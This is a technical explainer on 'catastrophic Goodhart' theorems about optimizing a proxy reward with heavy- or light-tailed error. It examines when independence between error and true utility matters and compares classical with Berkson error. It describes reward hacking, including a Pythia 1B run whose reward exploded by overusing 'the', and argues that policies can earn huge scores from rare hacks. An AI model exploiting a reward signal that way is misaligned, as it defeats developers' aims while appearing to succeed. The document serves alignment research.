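# Independence between proxy error and true utility in catastrophic Goodhart theorems

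## The theorems and where they assume independence

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. It is often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law matters for artificial intelligence because developers usually train a system on a proxy for what they want, and training is very good at raising the proxy score.

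Since 2023, a handful of theorems have addressed what happens to true utility, meaning how good the outcome really is, as optimization pressure on a proxy score grows without limit. Roughly, if extreme errors in the score are not too rare, the pressure can produce no gain in true utility. If they are rare enough, it raises true utility as high as one likes. Several of the theorems assume that the errors are statistically independent of true utility. Their authors doubt that this holds in practice, so it matters which results depend on the assumption.

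### True value, proxy and error

Take a coach who picks basketball players by height alone. The coach wants ability on the court: call that the true value, V. The coach selects on height, which, once converted into the same units as ability, is the proxy, U. The error X is the difference between them, X = U − V, so that

U = V + X.

A candidate can have a high U because he has real ability or because his height overstates his ability. In the basketball example from *New paper* (2018), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the best player is only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good.

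Training from human feedback, a common way of turning a raw language model into a useful assistant, has the same structure. Developers start with a language model trained on a large body of text. They collect human judgments of answers and fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. Then they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. U is the reward model's score for an answer, V is how good the answer really is, and X is the reward model's error, which may come from too little data, human biases or something else. The language model before this last step is the base policy (a policy is a rule that gives each possible output a probability). Its outputs define a starting distribution of U, V and X.

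Writing a score as the true value plus some error assumes nothing, because any score can be written that way. The substantive assumption is that the error is independent of the true value, so knowing how good an answer is gives no information about how far off its score will be.

The assumption that proxy error is independent of true utility fits regressional Goodhart much better than extremal Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) includes both among its four mechanisms. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise, so the chosen outcome is worse than its score. In extremal Goodhart, very high scores occur only in unfamiliar conditions, where the ordinary relation between proxy and true value breaks down. If height is a proxy for basketball ability, a seven-footer who plays worse than his height suggests illustrates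 the regressional kind. MIRI's example of the extremal kind is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, who needed leg braces to walk. Independent noise has the same distribution at every true value, so it can model the regressional case but not the extremal one.

### Heavy tails, light tails and two models of optimization

A variable X is heavy-tailed if P(X > x) falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(ax) · P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every a > 0. Lognormal, Pareto and Student's t distributions are heavy-tailed. A light tail, such as the normal distribution's, falls at least as fast as some exponential. If two independent heavy-tailed draws have a huge sum, most likely one draw is huge and the other ordinary, whereas two independent normal draws with a huge sum are probably both fairly large.

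"Optimization" also needs a definition, and the theorems use two.

Threshold selection keeps only the outcomes whose proxy score U is at least t. The quantity of interest is E[V | U ≥ t], the average true value V of those outcomes, as t goes to infinity. For example, someone might draw random documents until one gets a high enough rating.

The KL-penalized optimum is closer to what developers do in training from human feedback. KL divergence measures how far a policy π has moved from the base policy π₀:

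KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ), summed over outputs y.

It grows large when π often produces outputs that π₀ almost never would. The optimum is the policy that maximizes

E[U under π] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. A small β means a long leash. When a maximum exists it has a simple form: the optimum multiplies the base probability of each output by e^(U/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. That recipe works only if the average of e^(U/β) under the base policy is finite. For a heavy-tailed U it never is, at any β, and then the objective has no maximum at all.

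*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), a NeurIPS paper, has the fullest set of results, with six theorems and a corollary. The title is the paper's term for the case where the proxy score rises without limit while the expected true value ends no higher than under the base policy. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization achieves nothing, not that it causes a disaster.

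### Threshold selection: Theorems 5 and 6

The threshold results were published before the paper's other results, although they are numbered last. Two of the paper's co-authors published them in May 2023 in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) and a technical sequel, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*.

Theorem 5 is the pessimistic one. Suppose that X and V are independent, that V has a finite mean, and that X is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than heavy-tailed: P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) tends to 2 for two independent copies of X, which makes precise the idea that a huge sum comes from one huge term. Suppose too that V has a clearly lighter tail than X, so that t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) tends to 0 for some p > 1. Then

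E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

Very strong selection leaves the average true value where it began.

To see why, ask how likely an outcome with true value v is to survive. It needs an error of at least t − v. So the density of V among the survivors is proportional to

f(v) · P(X ≥ t − v),

where f is V's original density. Independence enters in this expression. It allows one and the same error distribution to serve for every v; without it the second factor would be P(X ≥ t − v | V = v), which could do almost anything as v changes.

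When the error is independent of v, the result depends on how fast the chance of survival rises with v. If the error has tail P(X > x) = x⁻³, an outcome with v = 3 is about 10% more likely to survive a threshold of 100 than one with v = 0, but less than 1% more likely to survive a threshold of 1,000. At high thresholds, the tail is so flat that three extra points of true utility barely affect survival, so the survivors have nearly the same distribution of v as the original population, but with enormous errors.

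To show that no other range of v changes this result, Kwa and colleagues split the line into four regions using a slowly growing boundary h(t). Below −h(t), V is too rare to matter. Between −h(t) and h(t), which eventually holds nearly all of V's probability, the flat error tail leaves the shape of V's distribution unchanged. Between h(t) and t − h(t), V and X would both have to be moderately large, which is unlikely when errors are subexponential. Above t − h(t), V would have to reach the threshold nearly on its own, and its light tail makes that too unlikely to matter. If V instead has the heavier tail by the same margin, the roles swap and selection goes entirely into true value.

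Theorem 6 is the optimistic counterpart. Keep independence, but let the error's tail fall so fast that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) tends to 0, as it does for a normal error. Then for any V with a finite mean and no upper bound,

E[V | X + V ≥ t] → ∞ as t → ∞.

If the error is instead standard normal and the threshold is 10, an outcome with v = 3 needs an error of at least 7 to pass, and an outcome with v = 0 needs at least 10. The outcome with v = 3 is therefore more than a hundred billion times as likely to pass.

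The proof runs on such ratios. Pick any level c and compare the survivors below c with those above c + 1. Their ratio is at most

[ P(X > t − c) / P(X > t − c − 1) ] · 1 / P(V > c + 1),

and the first factor goes to zero. So outcomes below c drop out of the surviving population. The few that remain cannot drag the average far down either, because under independence selection favours the better outcomes among them too. Since c was arbitrary, the average passes every level. Both steps use independence, the first to apply one error tail to all outcomes and the second to guarantee that a better outcome is never less likely to survive.

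Exponential error tails fall between the two theorems. If P(X > x) = e⁻ˣ, the ratio in Theorem 6 stays at 1/e rather than falling to 0. A sample with V = v passes the threshold t with probability e^−(t − v), so selection reweights V in proportion to e^v, whatever the threshold. If V is standard normal, the average V of the selected samples tends to 1 as t grows, so the gain is positive but bounded. Light-tailed error therefore doesn't guarantee unlimited gain, which needs an error tail lighter than every exponential, or close to it.

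Kwa and colleagues also simulated the independent case. They drew N samples and kept the one with the highest proxy score U, with N running from 1 to 65,536 and 100 trials at each setting. They gave the true value V twice the standard deviation of the error X wherever X had one, so that V accounted for most of the variation in U in ordinary samples. With normal errors, the V of the selected sample kept rising as N grew. With lognormal or Student's t errors, it rose at first, then began to decline at an N of roughly 100 to 1,000 in five of six settings and far later in the sixth. With errors from the Lévy distribution, which is so heavy-tailed that its variance is infinite, selection never produced a significant gain. Mild optimization can therefore still be useful despite the limit in Theorem 5. In most of these settings, a developer who stopped at N = 50 would have seen only improvement.

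Independence also rules out harm, at least under threshold selection, and *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives a short proof. When the error is fixed at some value x, independence means that V keeps its original distribution. Selection then requires V ≥ t − x, which cannot lower the average of V. This holds for every x, so it holds on average, and E[V | U ≥ t] is never below E[V], the base policy's average.

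Thomas and Kwa wrote in 2023 that their model made "two really strong assumptions": that optimization works like conditioning on a high score, and that the error X and the true value V are independent. They said real life violates both. For instance, ambitious plans probably vary more in their effects and are also harder to evaluate, so the error varies more when the true value does.

### The KL penalty without independence: Theorems 1 to 3 and Corollary 1

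A year later, a follow-up post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, replaced threshold selection with a KL penalty. Its negative result no longer assumed independence, which the authors by then considered the weakest part of the earlier work.

Theorem 1 concerns any heavy-tailed distribution Q with a finite mean. For every target M and every ε > 0 there is another distribution P with mean above M and KL(P‖Q) < ε. The construction is short. Choose a far-off point t and scale up the part of Q beyond t until it holds probability c/t, shrinking the rest to make room. The moved probability sits at values above t, so the mean rises by about c or more. The cost in KL divergence is at most about

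(c/t) · log( 1 / P(X > t) ).

Under a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the cost goes to zero as t moves out.

With the tail x⁻³ again, putting a probability of one in 100,000 beyond one million raises the mean by about 15, at a divergence of about 0.0003 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). With the exponential tail e⁻ˣ, the same change raises the mean by about 10, at a divergence of about 10 nats. The KL penalty deters the second change but is negligible for the first.

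Theorem 2 is the converse for light tails. If Q is light-tailed, a distribution P at a bounded KL divergence from Q has a bounded mean, and as the divergence goes to zero the two means come together. Kwa and colleagues argue that the cheapest way to raise a mean is to multiply probabilities by an exponential factor, and that under a light tail a mild factor of this kind yields only a finite shift. A standard inequality gives the same result. For any λ > 0,

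E_P[V] ≤ ( KL(P‖Q) + log E_Q[e^(λV)] ) / λ.

If V has mean zero under Q and a light upper tail, the logarithm shrinks faster than λ as λ approaches zero. The right-hand side then also approaches zero, provided the divergence shrinks faster than λ too. For a normal V with standard deviation σ, the largest possible shift at divergence d is exactly σ√(2d).

Theorem 3 extends Theorem 1 from probability distributions to language models. It covers settings in which each action fully determines the next state and the score depends only on the final state. Text generation fits because each step appends a token and the reward model scores the finished answer. The proof reweights whole answers by a factor that depends only on their score, then derives the next-token probabilities that would produce the reweighted answers. The resulting policy can combine an arbitrarily high proxy score with an arbitrarily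 small KL divergence.

Corollary 1 combines the earlier results. When the true value V is light-tailed and error makes the proxy score U heavy-tailed, there are policies whose expected U goes to infinity while their KL divergence from the base policy goes to zero and their expected V approaches a level no higher than the base policy's.

The corollary holds under any dependence between X and V because the argument about V doesn't use X. The divergence between two policies over whole outputs is at least as large as the divergence between the distributions of any quantity computed from those outputs, including V. So if a policy hardly differs from the base policy, its distribution of V hardly differs either, and a light-tailed V has no outcomes extreme enough for such a small shift in probability to move its mean much. In the numerical example, a divergence of 0.0003 nats allows the mean of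 a normal V to shift by at most 2.4% of a standard deviation. The result is the same whether the huge errors fall on excellent answers, terrible ones or a random mixture, because the policy so rarely produces them.

Dependence can't rescue the situation by making U light-tailed either, provided V is light-tailed in both directions. If X exceeds 2t and V is no lower than −t, then U exceeds t, so

P(U > t) ≥ P(X > 2t) − P(V < −t).

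The first term on the right is heavy-tailed and the second falls exponentially, so U is heavy-tailed whatever the dependence between X and V. The condition on V's lower tail also matters because, if very bad outcomes were heavy-tailed, a tiny shift in probability could greatly lower the mean of V. This is why the corollary should say "no higher than" rather than "equal to".

### What the corollary leaves open

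Corollary 1 is an existence result. Kwa and colleagues describe the low-divergence policies as one family of high-performing policies, not as the unique optimum. They think training under a KL penalty could drive the divergence to zero, but that both the score and the divergence would more likely grow without limit, which leaves room for V to grow too. For example, mixing the same rare outputs with enormous errors into a policy that has moved a moderate distance from π₀ and gives much better answers also sends the proxy score to infinity. Because the objective has no maximum, it does not favour a policy with no gain in V over one with a gain, and the details of training determine which one results.

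The corollary becomes a prediction when the objective rewards small divergence instead of only capping it. Suppose training maximizes a bounded function of the expected score, minus the KL divergence. Once the score is very high, raising it further adds almost nothing, so a policy can come close to the best attainable total only if its divergence is close to zero. Every near-optimal policy then has almost no gain in V, and this result still requires no assumption about dependence. For a fixed cap on the divergence, Kwa and colleagues think a negligible gain is likely but do not prove it. They argue, plausibly, that a system already earning huge scores from rare hacks gains more by making the hacks bigger than by maintaining its ordinary quality.

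They also deliberately produced the basic pattern once. They trained Pythia 1B, a small open language model, with a reward model's score as V and an artificial heavy-tailed error that grew with the number of times "the" appeared in the answer. Training adjusted the penalty to hold the KL divergence near 0.5. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text with somewhat too many uses of "the". Later the word dominated its answers, and the proxy score passed one billion. They note that clipping the rewards would have prevented this, so the run shows that training can find such behaviour, but not that it usually will.

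Corollary 1 does not cover the case where V is heavy-tailed. Theorem 2 no longer applies, and a very small change in the policy can move the average true value to any value. Kwa wrote in a comment under the 2024 post that the outcome "could be anything".

### The KL penalty with independence: Theorem 4

Theorem 4 is the positive result for KL-penalized training. If X and V are both light-tailed, V has no upper limit and U has a continuous distribution, then the expected true value at the KL-penalized optimum goes to infinity as β goes to 0. Independence does not appear in the formal statement, but it does appear in the heading above it and in the paper's discussion of its assumptions.

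The optimum multiplies base probabilities by e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) · e^(X/β), where V is true utility and X is the error. If X and V are independent under the base policy, the error factor cancels from V's distribution, leaving only the weight e^(V/β). As β shrinks, that weight moves V towards its highest values, which have no limit. If V is standard normal and X is normal, the average of V is exactly 1/β, whatever the variance of X. Without independence, the factor e^(X/β) does not cancel, and it shifts V towards the values that tend to occur with large errors, which may be good or bad.

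The theorem also has an implicit condition. Letting β go to 0 makes sense only if an optimum exists for every β, which requires tails lighter than every exponential. With the exponential error e⁻ˣ and a standard normal V, the average true value rises only to 1 as β falls to 1, while the average error goes to infinity. Below β = 1 there is no optimum. Threshold selection with the same error has the same cap of 1 on the average true value.

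| Result | Model of optimization | Tails | Conclusion | Needs X and V independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | Any change to a distribution | Heavy | Mean as high as desired at almost no KL divergence | No |
| Theorem 2 | Any change to a distribution | Light | Almost no KL divergence means almost no change in the mean | No |
| Theorem 3 | Policies of a language model | U heavy | Theorem 1 holds for policies | No |
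| Corollary 1 | Policies very close to the base policy | U heavy, V light | Some policies have unlimited U and no gain in V | No |
| Theorem 4 | KL-penalized optimum, β → 0 | X and V light, V without upper limit | Average V goes to infinity | Yes |
| Theorem 5 | Threshold selection, t → ∞ | X subexponential, V clearly lighter | Average V returns to the base policy's level | Yes |
| Theorem 6 | Threshold selection, t → ∞ | X lighter than exponential, V without upper limit | Average V goes to infinity | Yes |

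The two reassuring results, Theorems 4 and 6, both assume independence, as does Theorem 5, one of the two discouraging results. The other discouraging result, Corollary 1, holds without independence but establishes only that bad policies exist.

Kwa and colleagues write that independence "seems to be violated in practice". They looked for a weaker condition to replace it, but report that the intuitively obvious candidates make the theorems false. In their counterexample, the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true utility, yet strong selection still produces no gain in true utility.

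## What decides the outcome once error may depend on true value

Without independence, the error X can have a different distribution at each true value v, and the result of optimization depends on how those distributions compare. The result depends on how likely a very large error is at each v under threshold selection, and on the average of e^(X/β) at each v at the KL-penalized optimum. The average error at each v is a poor guide to the result.

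Suppose the base policy gives good answers (V = 1) half the time and poor answers (V = 0) the other half. The error is normal with mean zero for both, but its standard deviation is 1 for good answers and 2 for poor ones, perhaps because the reward model's training data included few poor answers of this kind.

### Threshold selection

By Bayes' rule, the density of V among the outcomes that pass the threshold t is proportional to

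f(v) · P(X ≥ t − v | V = v),

where f is again V's original density. A better outcome still has a head start, but a worse one can overtake it if large errors are likelier there.

In the example, a good answer passes if its error is at least t − 1, which is t − 1 standard deviations. A poor answer passes if its error is at least t, which is only t/2 standard deviations. At t = 1, good answers make up 62% of those that pass. At t = 2, both kinds need an error of one standard deviation, so the share falls back to 50%. At t = 6, a good answer needs five standard deviations and a poor one needs three, so the poor answer is about 4,700 times as likely to pass. Nearly all the answers that pass at a high threshold are therefore poor, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero for both kinds.

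El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) describe the same effect informally in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They write that over-optimizing a measure tends to push the goal towards the values at which the discrepancy between measure and goal has its thickest tail.

The formula also corrects the counterexample that Kwa and colleagues give to weakening independence in Theorem 6. In it, V is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and exactly zero otherwise. Under strong selection, the average V tends to 1, rather than to the base policy's average of 0 as they state. Nearly all outcomes that pass the threshold have V between −1 and 1, because any outside that range would have to reach it on true value alone. Within the range, the error has the same normal distribution for every V, so the advantage of a higher V grows as the threshold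 t rises. At t = 20, an outcome with v = 1 is about 140 times as likely to pass as one with v = 0. Their broader point still holds, because a gain of 1 is far from an unlimited gain. One can remove the gain entirely by making the error's standard deviation peak at v = 0, for instance by setting it to 2 − v² inside the range.

### The KL-penalized optimum

At the KL-penalized optimum, each output's base probability carries a factor e^(U/β), so adding up the outputs that share a true value v gives a density proportional to

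f(v) · e^(v/β) · E[ e^(X/β) | V = v ].

Under independence the last factor is constant and cancels, as in Theorem 4, so V ends up distributed as if the developer had optimized V itself at the same β. The error then costs nothing, in the sense that a developer with a perfect measure and the same β would do no better. (The perfect measure would get there at a smaller KL divergence, because none of the divergence would go into raising the error.)

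Under dependence, the optimum treats each true value as if its score were

v + β · log E[ e^(X/β) | V = v ].

If the error at each v is normal with mean b(v) and standard deviation s(v), this effective score is v + b(v) + s(v)²/(2β). The formula adds the mean error unchanged but divides the variance by 2β, so the variance term dominates as β shrinks.

In the example, the effective score is 1 + 1/(2β) for good answers and 2/β for poor ones, so good answers score higher only when β is above 1.5. As the developer relaxes the penalty, the share of good answers rises to 54% at β = 3, returns to 50% at β = 1.5 and falls to 2% at β = 0.5.

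All this requires the average of e^(U/β) under the base policy to be finite, which can fail even when the conditional average at each v is finite. For example, suppose V is standard normal and the error at v is normal with variance 1 + v². Every conditional average is then finite at every β, but the overall average is infinite when β is 1 or less, because the conditional average grows with v at least as fast as the normal density of V shrinks. No optimum exists for such β, even though the error has a light tail at each true value.

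### The regression curve

Threshold selection, the KL-penalized optimum, and picking the highest-scoring of N samples all multiply an output's probability by a factor that depends only on its proxy score. For any method that does this, there is a simpler way to determine the outcome, without using the conditional distributions of the error.

Call the factor w(U), and let r(u) = E[V | U = u] be the regression curve, the average true value at each proxy score under the base policy. Then

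E_new[V] = E[ V · w(U) ] = E[ r(U) · w(U) ] = E_new[ r(U) ].

The middle step holds because w depends only on the score. Optimization changes the probabilities of any two answers with the same score by the same factor, so the mix of true values at that score doesn't change. Only the frequency of each score changes, so the new expected true value is the average of the old curve of expected true value against score, taken over the new distribution of scores.

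In the example, r(u) is the share of good answers among those that score u. It peaks at about 70% near a score of 1.3 and falls to 1.5% by a score of 5, so no reweighting by score can produce more than about 70% good answers. To come close to that, the developer would have to aim for scores around 1.3 and reject higher ones.

The curve also shows when the two models of optimization must agree. If r(u) approaches a level L as u grows, then E[V | U ≥ t] tends to L as t grows, because it is an average of r over scores above t. If the KL-penalized optimum also exists for every β and scores have no upper limit, the probability it places above any fixed score tends to 1 as β goes to 0, so its average V also tends to L.

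The KL penalty favours methods that leave the curve unchanged. The divergence between two policies over whole outputs is the sum of the divergence between their score distributions and the average divergence among outputs that share a score. Kwa and colleagues use this in their proof of Theorem 3, where reweighting whole outputs by score makes the second term zero. Reweighting by score therefore reaches any target distribution of scores with the least divergence. Real training can stop short of the optimum and change which outputs it gives at a particular score, and then the rule fails.

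Corollary 1 holds under any dependence between error and true value because, when V is light-tailed and the score is heavy-tailed, the average of r(u) over very high scores grows more slowly than the score.

### Heavy-tailed error and the tail weight

With heavy-tailed errors, one function often contains everything that matters about the dependence. Define the tail weight at v as

h(v) = lim P(X > x | V = v) / P(X > x), as x → ∞.

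The tail weight at v measures how much likelier a very large error is when the true value is v than on average. A tail weight of 2 means that such an error is twice as likely. If error and true value are independent, the tail weight is 1 at every v.

If the two kinds of answers have heavy-tailed errors instead of normal ones, and a very large error is three times as likely for poor answers as for good ones, then h(0) = 1.5 and h(1) = 0.5. At a very high threshold, the good answers' one-point advantage no longer matters, so they pass one third as often as poor ones and make up 25% of the answers that pass. Their share stays at 25% as the threshold rises further, whereas with normal errors it went to zero.

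The general result is that, for a V with a lighter tail than the error,

E[V | U ≥ t] → E[ V · h(V) ] = E[V] + Cov(V, h(V)), as t → ∞.

Strong selection raises the average true value if very large errors are more likely among better outcomes, and lowers it if they are more likely among worse ones. If error and true value are independent, the covariance between true value and the chance of a very large error is zero, which gives the conclusion of Theorem 5.

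A proof needs three conditions:

1. The error's tail is flat enough that P(X > t − a(t)) / P(X > t) tends to 1 for some boundary a(t) that goes to infinity and stays below t/2.
2. For large x, the ratio P(X > x | V = v) / P(X > x) tends to h(v) at each v and never exceeds some bound H(v), where E[(1 + |V|) · H(V)] is finite.
3. V has so light an upper tail that the part of its mean coming from values above a(t) is negligible compared with P(X > t).

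A standard normal V meets the first and third conditions with a(t) = √t if the error has a power-law or lognormal tail.

For V below a(t), dividing the density of the survivors by P(X > t) gives f(v) times the ratio in the second condition, taken at x = t − v, times P(X > t − v) / P(X > t). The second factor tends to h(v) and the last tends to 1. Their product stays below 2H(v) for large t, so the limit can move inside the average. For V above a(t), the third condition makes the contribution vanish, even if every such outcome passes. The survivors' density therefore tends to f(v) · h(v), and their average tends to E[V · h(V)].

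The same bound implies that E[h(V)] = 1. At every finite x, the ratio averages 1 over V because the conditional probabilities average to the overall probability. The bound H ensures that this average is still 1 in the limit.

For example, let V be standard normal and h(v) = exp(kv − k²/2), which averages 1. Multiplying the normal density by h shifts it by k. As t grows, the distribution of the survivors' true values therefore approaches a normal with mean k and standard deviation 1, and E[V | U ≥ t] tends to k. Strong selection raises average true value by one standard deviation if k is 1 and lowers it by the same amount if k is −1.

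One error with this tail weight is X = e^(kV/3) · Z, where Z is noise independent of V whose tail falls like x⁻³, such as Student's t with three degrees of freedom. Typical errors grow by 40% with each standard deviation of true value when k = 1, and shrink by 28% when k = −1. In both cases the error averages zero at every true value and has zero correlation with V, so these two common checks can't show whether selection will help or harm. The effect is larger for lighter power-law tails. If the tail of Z falls like x⁻⁶, the same 40% growth gives a gain of 2 instead of 1.

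Selection produces no gain whenever h is uncorrelated with V, and independence is only one such case. For example, if V is standard normal and h(v) = v², very large errors are most common among the best and worst outcomes. The selected outcomes still have an average value of zero, although few of them are middling.

The covariance formula also applies to best-of-N selection. Any method whose factor w(U) rises with the score is a mixture of threshold selections, and best-of-N's mixture shifts to higher thresholds as N grows. There is no corresponding result for the KL-penalized optimum, because that optimum doesn't exist when the score is heavy-tailed.

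### Results on sums of dependent heavy-tailed variables

Actuaries used the tail weight years before anyone applied it to proxies. *Extremes on the discounted aggregate claims in a time dependent risk model* (Asimit and Badescu, 2010) studies an insurer whose claim sizes X depend on the waiting time W since the previous claim. Its central assumption is that P(X > x | W = w) behaves like g(w) · P(X > x) for large x, so g is the tail weight with W in place of V. *Subexponential tails of discounted aggregate claims in a time-dependent renewal risk model* (Li, Tang and Wu, 2010) also describes the dependence through the conditional tail of the claim size.

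Asimit and Badescu work out g for five standard copulas, which are ways of joining two variables through their quantiles. Replacing the waiting time with V gives the limits below for a standard normal V and an error with a power-law tail. The quantile of v is q, which runs from 0 to 1, and θ, θ₁ and θ₂ set the strength of the dependence.

| Copula | Tail weight at quantile q | Average tail weight | Limit of the average V |
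|---|---|---|---|
| Ali-Mikhail-Haq | 1 + θ(2q − 1) | 1 | 0.56θ |
| Clayton | (1 + θ)q^θ | 1 | Average of the best of 1 + θ draws of V |
| Gumbel-Barnett | 1 − θ − θ log q | 1 | −0.90θ |
| Fréchet | 1 − θ₁ − θ₂ | Below 1 | +∞ if θ₂ > θ₁, −∞ if θ₁ > θ₂ |
| Marshall-Olkin | 1 − θ₁ | Below 1 | +∞ |

In the Clayton row with θ = 9, selecting as hard as possible on a proxy with heavy-tailed error raises expected true value by 1.54 standard deviations, the same gain as choosing the truly best of ten random outcomes.

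In the Fréchet and Marshall-Olkin rows, the tail weight averages less than 1, so both the bound H and the covariance formula fail. At every fixed v, very large errors are rarer than average. The missing weight is at values of V that become more extreme as the error grows. In the Fréchet case, a fraction θ₂ of outcomes have V and X at the same quantile, so an error in the top millionth comes with a true value in the top millionth. Another fraction θ₁ have them at opposite quantiles. Someone who looked only at ordinary true values would find a constant tail weight, as under independence, and would miss the extreme values of V that decide the result.

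Most papers in this literature study a different question, how fast the tail of a sum falls. Ko and Tang, in *Sums of Dependent Nonnegative Random Variables with Subexponential Tails*, assume that conditioning on any large value of one variable raises the other's tail probability by at most a fixed factor. The tail of the sum is then the same as under independence, and they conclude that subexponentiality "eliminates the impact of the dependence" on it. Geluk and Tang (2009), in *Asymptotic Tail Probabilities of Sums of Dependent Subexponential Random Variables*, also study the tail of the sum.

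For a light enough V, even the fixed multiple is unnecessary. Foss and Richards (2008), in *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables*, point out that if the second variable rarely exceeds a boundary like a(t) above, adding it leaves the heavy tail unchanged however strong the dependence is. (They credit Claudia Klüppelberg with the observation for power-law tails.)

These theorems concern how many outcomes pass the threshold, but the expected true value depends on which ones pass, so the theorems don't show that dependence is harmless for proxies. In the normal example, the fraction of outcomes that passes is asymptotically P(X > t) for every k, yet the average V of those outcomes is k.

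The actuarial work gives some idea of how far out such limits become accurate. Asimit and Badescu ran 10 million simulations for each setting and compared the simulated probability of a huge claims total with the value from their formula. When P(X > x) was exp(−x^(1/6)), the simulated probability was 16% to 18% above the formula at a level that one claim in 2,000 exceeds, and 6% to 8% above it at one in 20,000. For the heavier tail exp(−x^(1/10)), the gap was at most about 3% at both levels. The simulations concern a total of about 50 claims, so the figures don't apply directly to proxies, but they suggest that limits of this kind can be noticeably inaccurate at thresholds a real selection process would use.

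The tail weight stops being useful when the shape of the tail, not just its height, varies with the true value. In one of Foss and Richards' examples, the tail is (1 + x)^(−η), with the exponent η drawn uniformly between 1 and 2. For every exponent above 1, the conditional tail eventually becomes negligible compared with the average tail, so the tail weight is zero almost everywhere. Outcomes with exponents close to 1 produce nearly all the very large values, but the concentration is slow. Among draws above one million, the exponent still averages about 1.07. Their theorem on sums still holds in this example. If η depended on V, however, strong selection would concentrate on the true values with exponents closest to 1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang build a case of this kind in which outcomes can be arbitrarily bad, the tail grows thicker as they get worse, and the expected true value of the selected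 outcomes goes to minus infinity.

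## Error around the true value and error around the estimate

The assumption that error is independent of the true value is the standard one for measuring instruments, and statisticians call it classical error. They use another model, Berkson error, when the truth scatters around the measurement instead. In the notation of proxy and true value, the two are

- classical error: U = V + X, with X independent of V;
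- Berkson error: V = U + e, with e independent of U and zero on average.

Each equation is a rearrangement of the other. The models differ only in which quantity the error is independent of, and this determines whether heavy-tailed errors can ruin selection.

### An example of each

Researchers in the Framingham Heart Study wanted to relate heart disease to each participant's long-term average blood pressure, but they had readings from only two exams. Carroll and Ruppert (2002), in a short course on measurement error, treat the difference between a reading and that average as classical error. The error comes from the day, the machine or the person taking the reading, and it is independent of the participant's long-term average.

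Berkson error is common in studies of workplace hazards. As *Shared and unshared exposure measurement error in occupational cohort studies* explains, researchers often estimate one exposure for a group of workers and assign it to each of them. The workers' true exposures then scatter around that estimate, so true exposures vary more than recorded ones, the opposite of classical error.

The name comes from Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician at the Mayo Clinic, who described the model in *Are There Two Regressions?* (1950). (Berkson's paradox is a different idea.) He considered experiments in which the experimenter sets a quantity to chosen values and the amount actually delivered misses them slightly. A straight line fitted to the results is unbiased even if the experimenter ignores those misses. Classical error does bias such a line. Carroll and Ruppert show that it multiplies the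 slope by

λ = Var(V) / ( Var(V) + Var(X) ),

so the slope halves when error and truth vary equally.

Something close to Berkson's model applies outside the laboratory, to any good prediction. Hyslop and Imbens (2001), in *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error*, studied survey answers that are the respondents' best predictions given what they know. In the working-paper version, they write that people who are aware of their own ignorance may treat a question about a value as a request for their best estimate. The error in such an answer is uncorrelated with the answer and necessarily correlated with the truth. A reward model is also a predictor, so it is natural to try this error model for it.

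### What a calibrated score guarantees

Call a score calibrated if, for every u, the outcomes that score u have an average true value of u. Berkson error makes a score calibrated, because

E[V | U = u] = u + E[e | U = u] = u.

The regression curve is then the diagonal. Selection by score only averages that curve over a new set of scores, so

E[V | U ≥ t] = E[U | U ≥ t] ≥ t.

Because the error e averages zero at each score, selected outcomes are on average exactly as good as their scores. The same is true of best-of-N selection and of the KL-penalized optimum where it exists. This holds however heavy the tail of e is. Some outcomes may differ enormously from their scores, but a method that uses only the score can't favour those that fall short.

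Calibration conflicts with the theorems' independence assumption. Since X = −e,

Cov(X, V) = Cov(−e, U + e) = −Var(e).

An outcome that is better than its score has a negative error, and outcomes like that are more common where the true value is high.

The covariance argument needs a finite variance, which heavy-tailed errors may lack. Another derivation avoids the problem and needs only that V has a finite mean. Suppose a score is calibrated and its error is also independent of V. Calibration makes the error average zero at every score, hence zero overall, and independence then makes it average zero at every true value. It follows that

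E[ (U − V) · arctan U ] = 0 and E[ (U − V) · arctan V ] = 0.

(Any bounded, strictly increasing function would do in place of arctan.) Subtracting gives

E[ (U − V) · (arctan U − arctan V) ] = 0.

The product inside is positive whenever U and V differ, so they never differ. A calibrated score can therefore satisfy the independence assumption of Theorems 4, 5 and 6 only if it has no error.

Corollary 1, which needs a heavy-tailed score and a light-tailed true value, can't apply to a calibrated score either. A calibrated score is an average of true values, and by Jensen's inequality

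E[ e^(aU) ] ≤ E[ e^(aV) ] for every a > 0.

If V is light-tailed, the right-hand side is finite for some a, so U is light-tailed too. A calibrated score can therefore be heavy-tailed only if V is. Kwa and colleagues mention trading profits as an example of heavy-tailed true reward.

A calibrated score can still be useless for selection. If a developer gave every output the score E[V], the scores would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help choose between outputs. More generally, selecting by a calibrated score can't raise the expected true value above the highest score the model gives.

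### A normal example

In the classical version, V and X are independent standard normals. In the Berkson version, U and e are independent normals with variance ½ each, which also makes V standard normal. The correlation between U and V is 0.71 in both versions.

| Threshold t | Classical: share passing | Average score | Average V | Berkson: share passing | Average score | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
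| 1 | 24% | 1.83 | 0.92 | 7.9% | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 7.9% | 2.64 | 1.32 | 0.23% | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| 3 | 1.7% | 3.51 | 1.75 | 0.001% | 3.15 | 3.15 |

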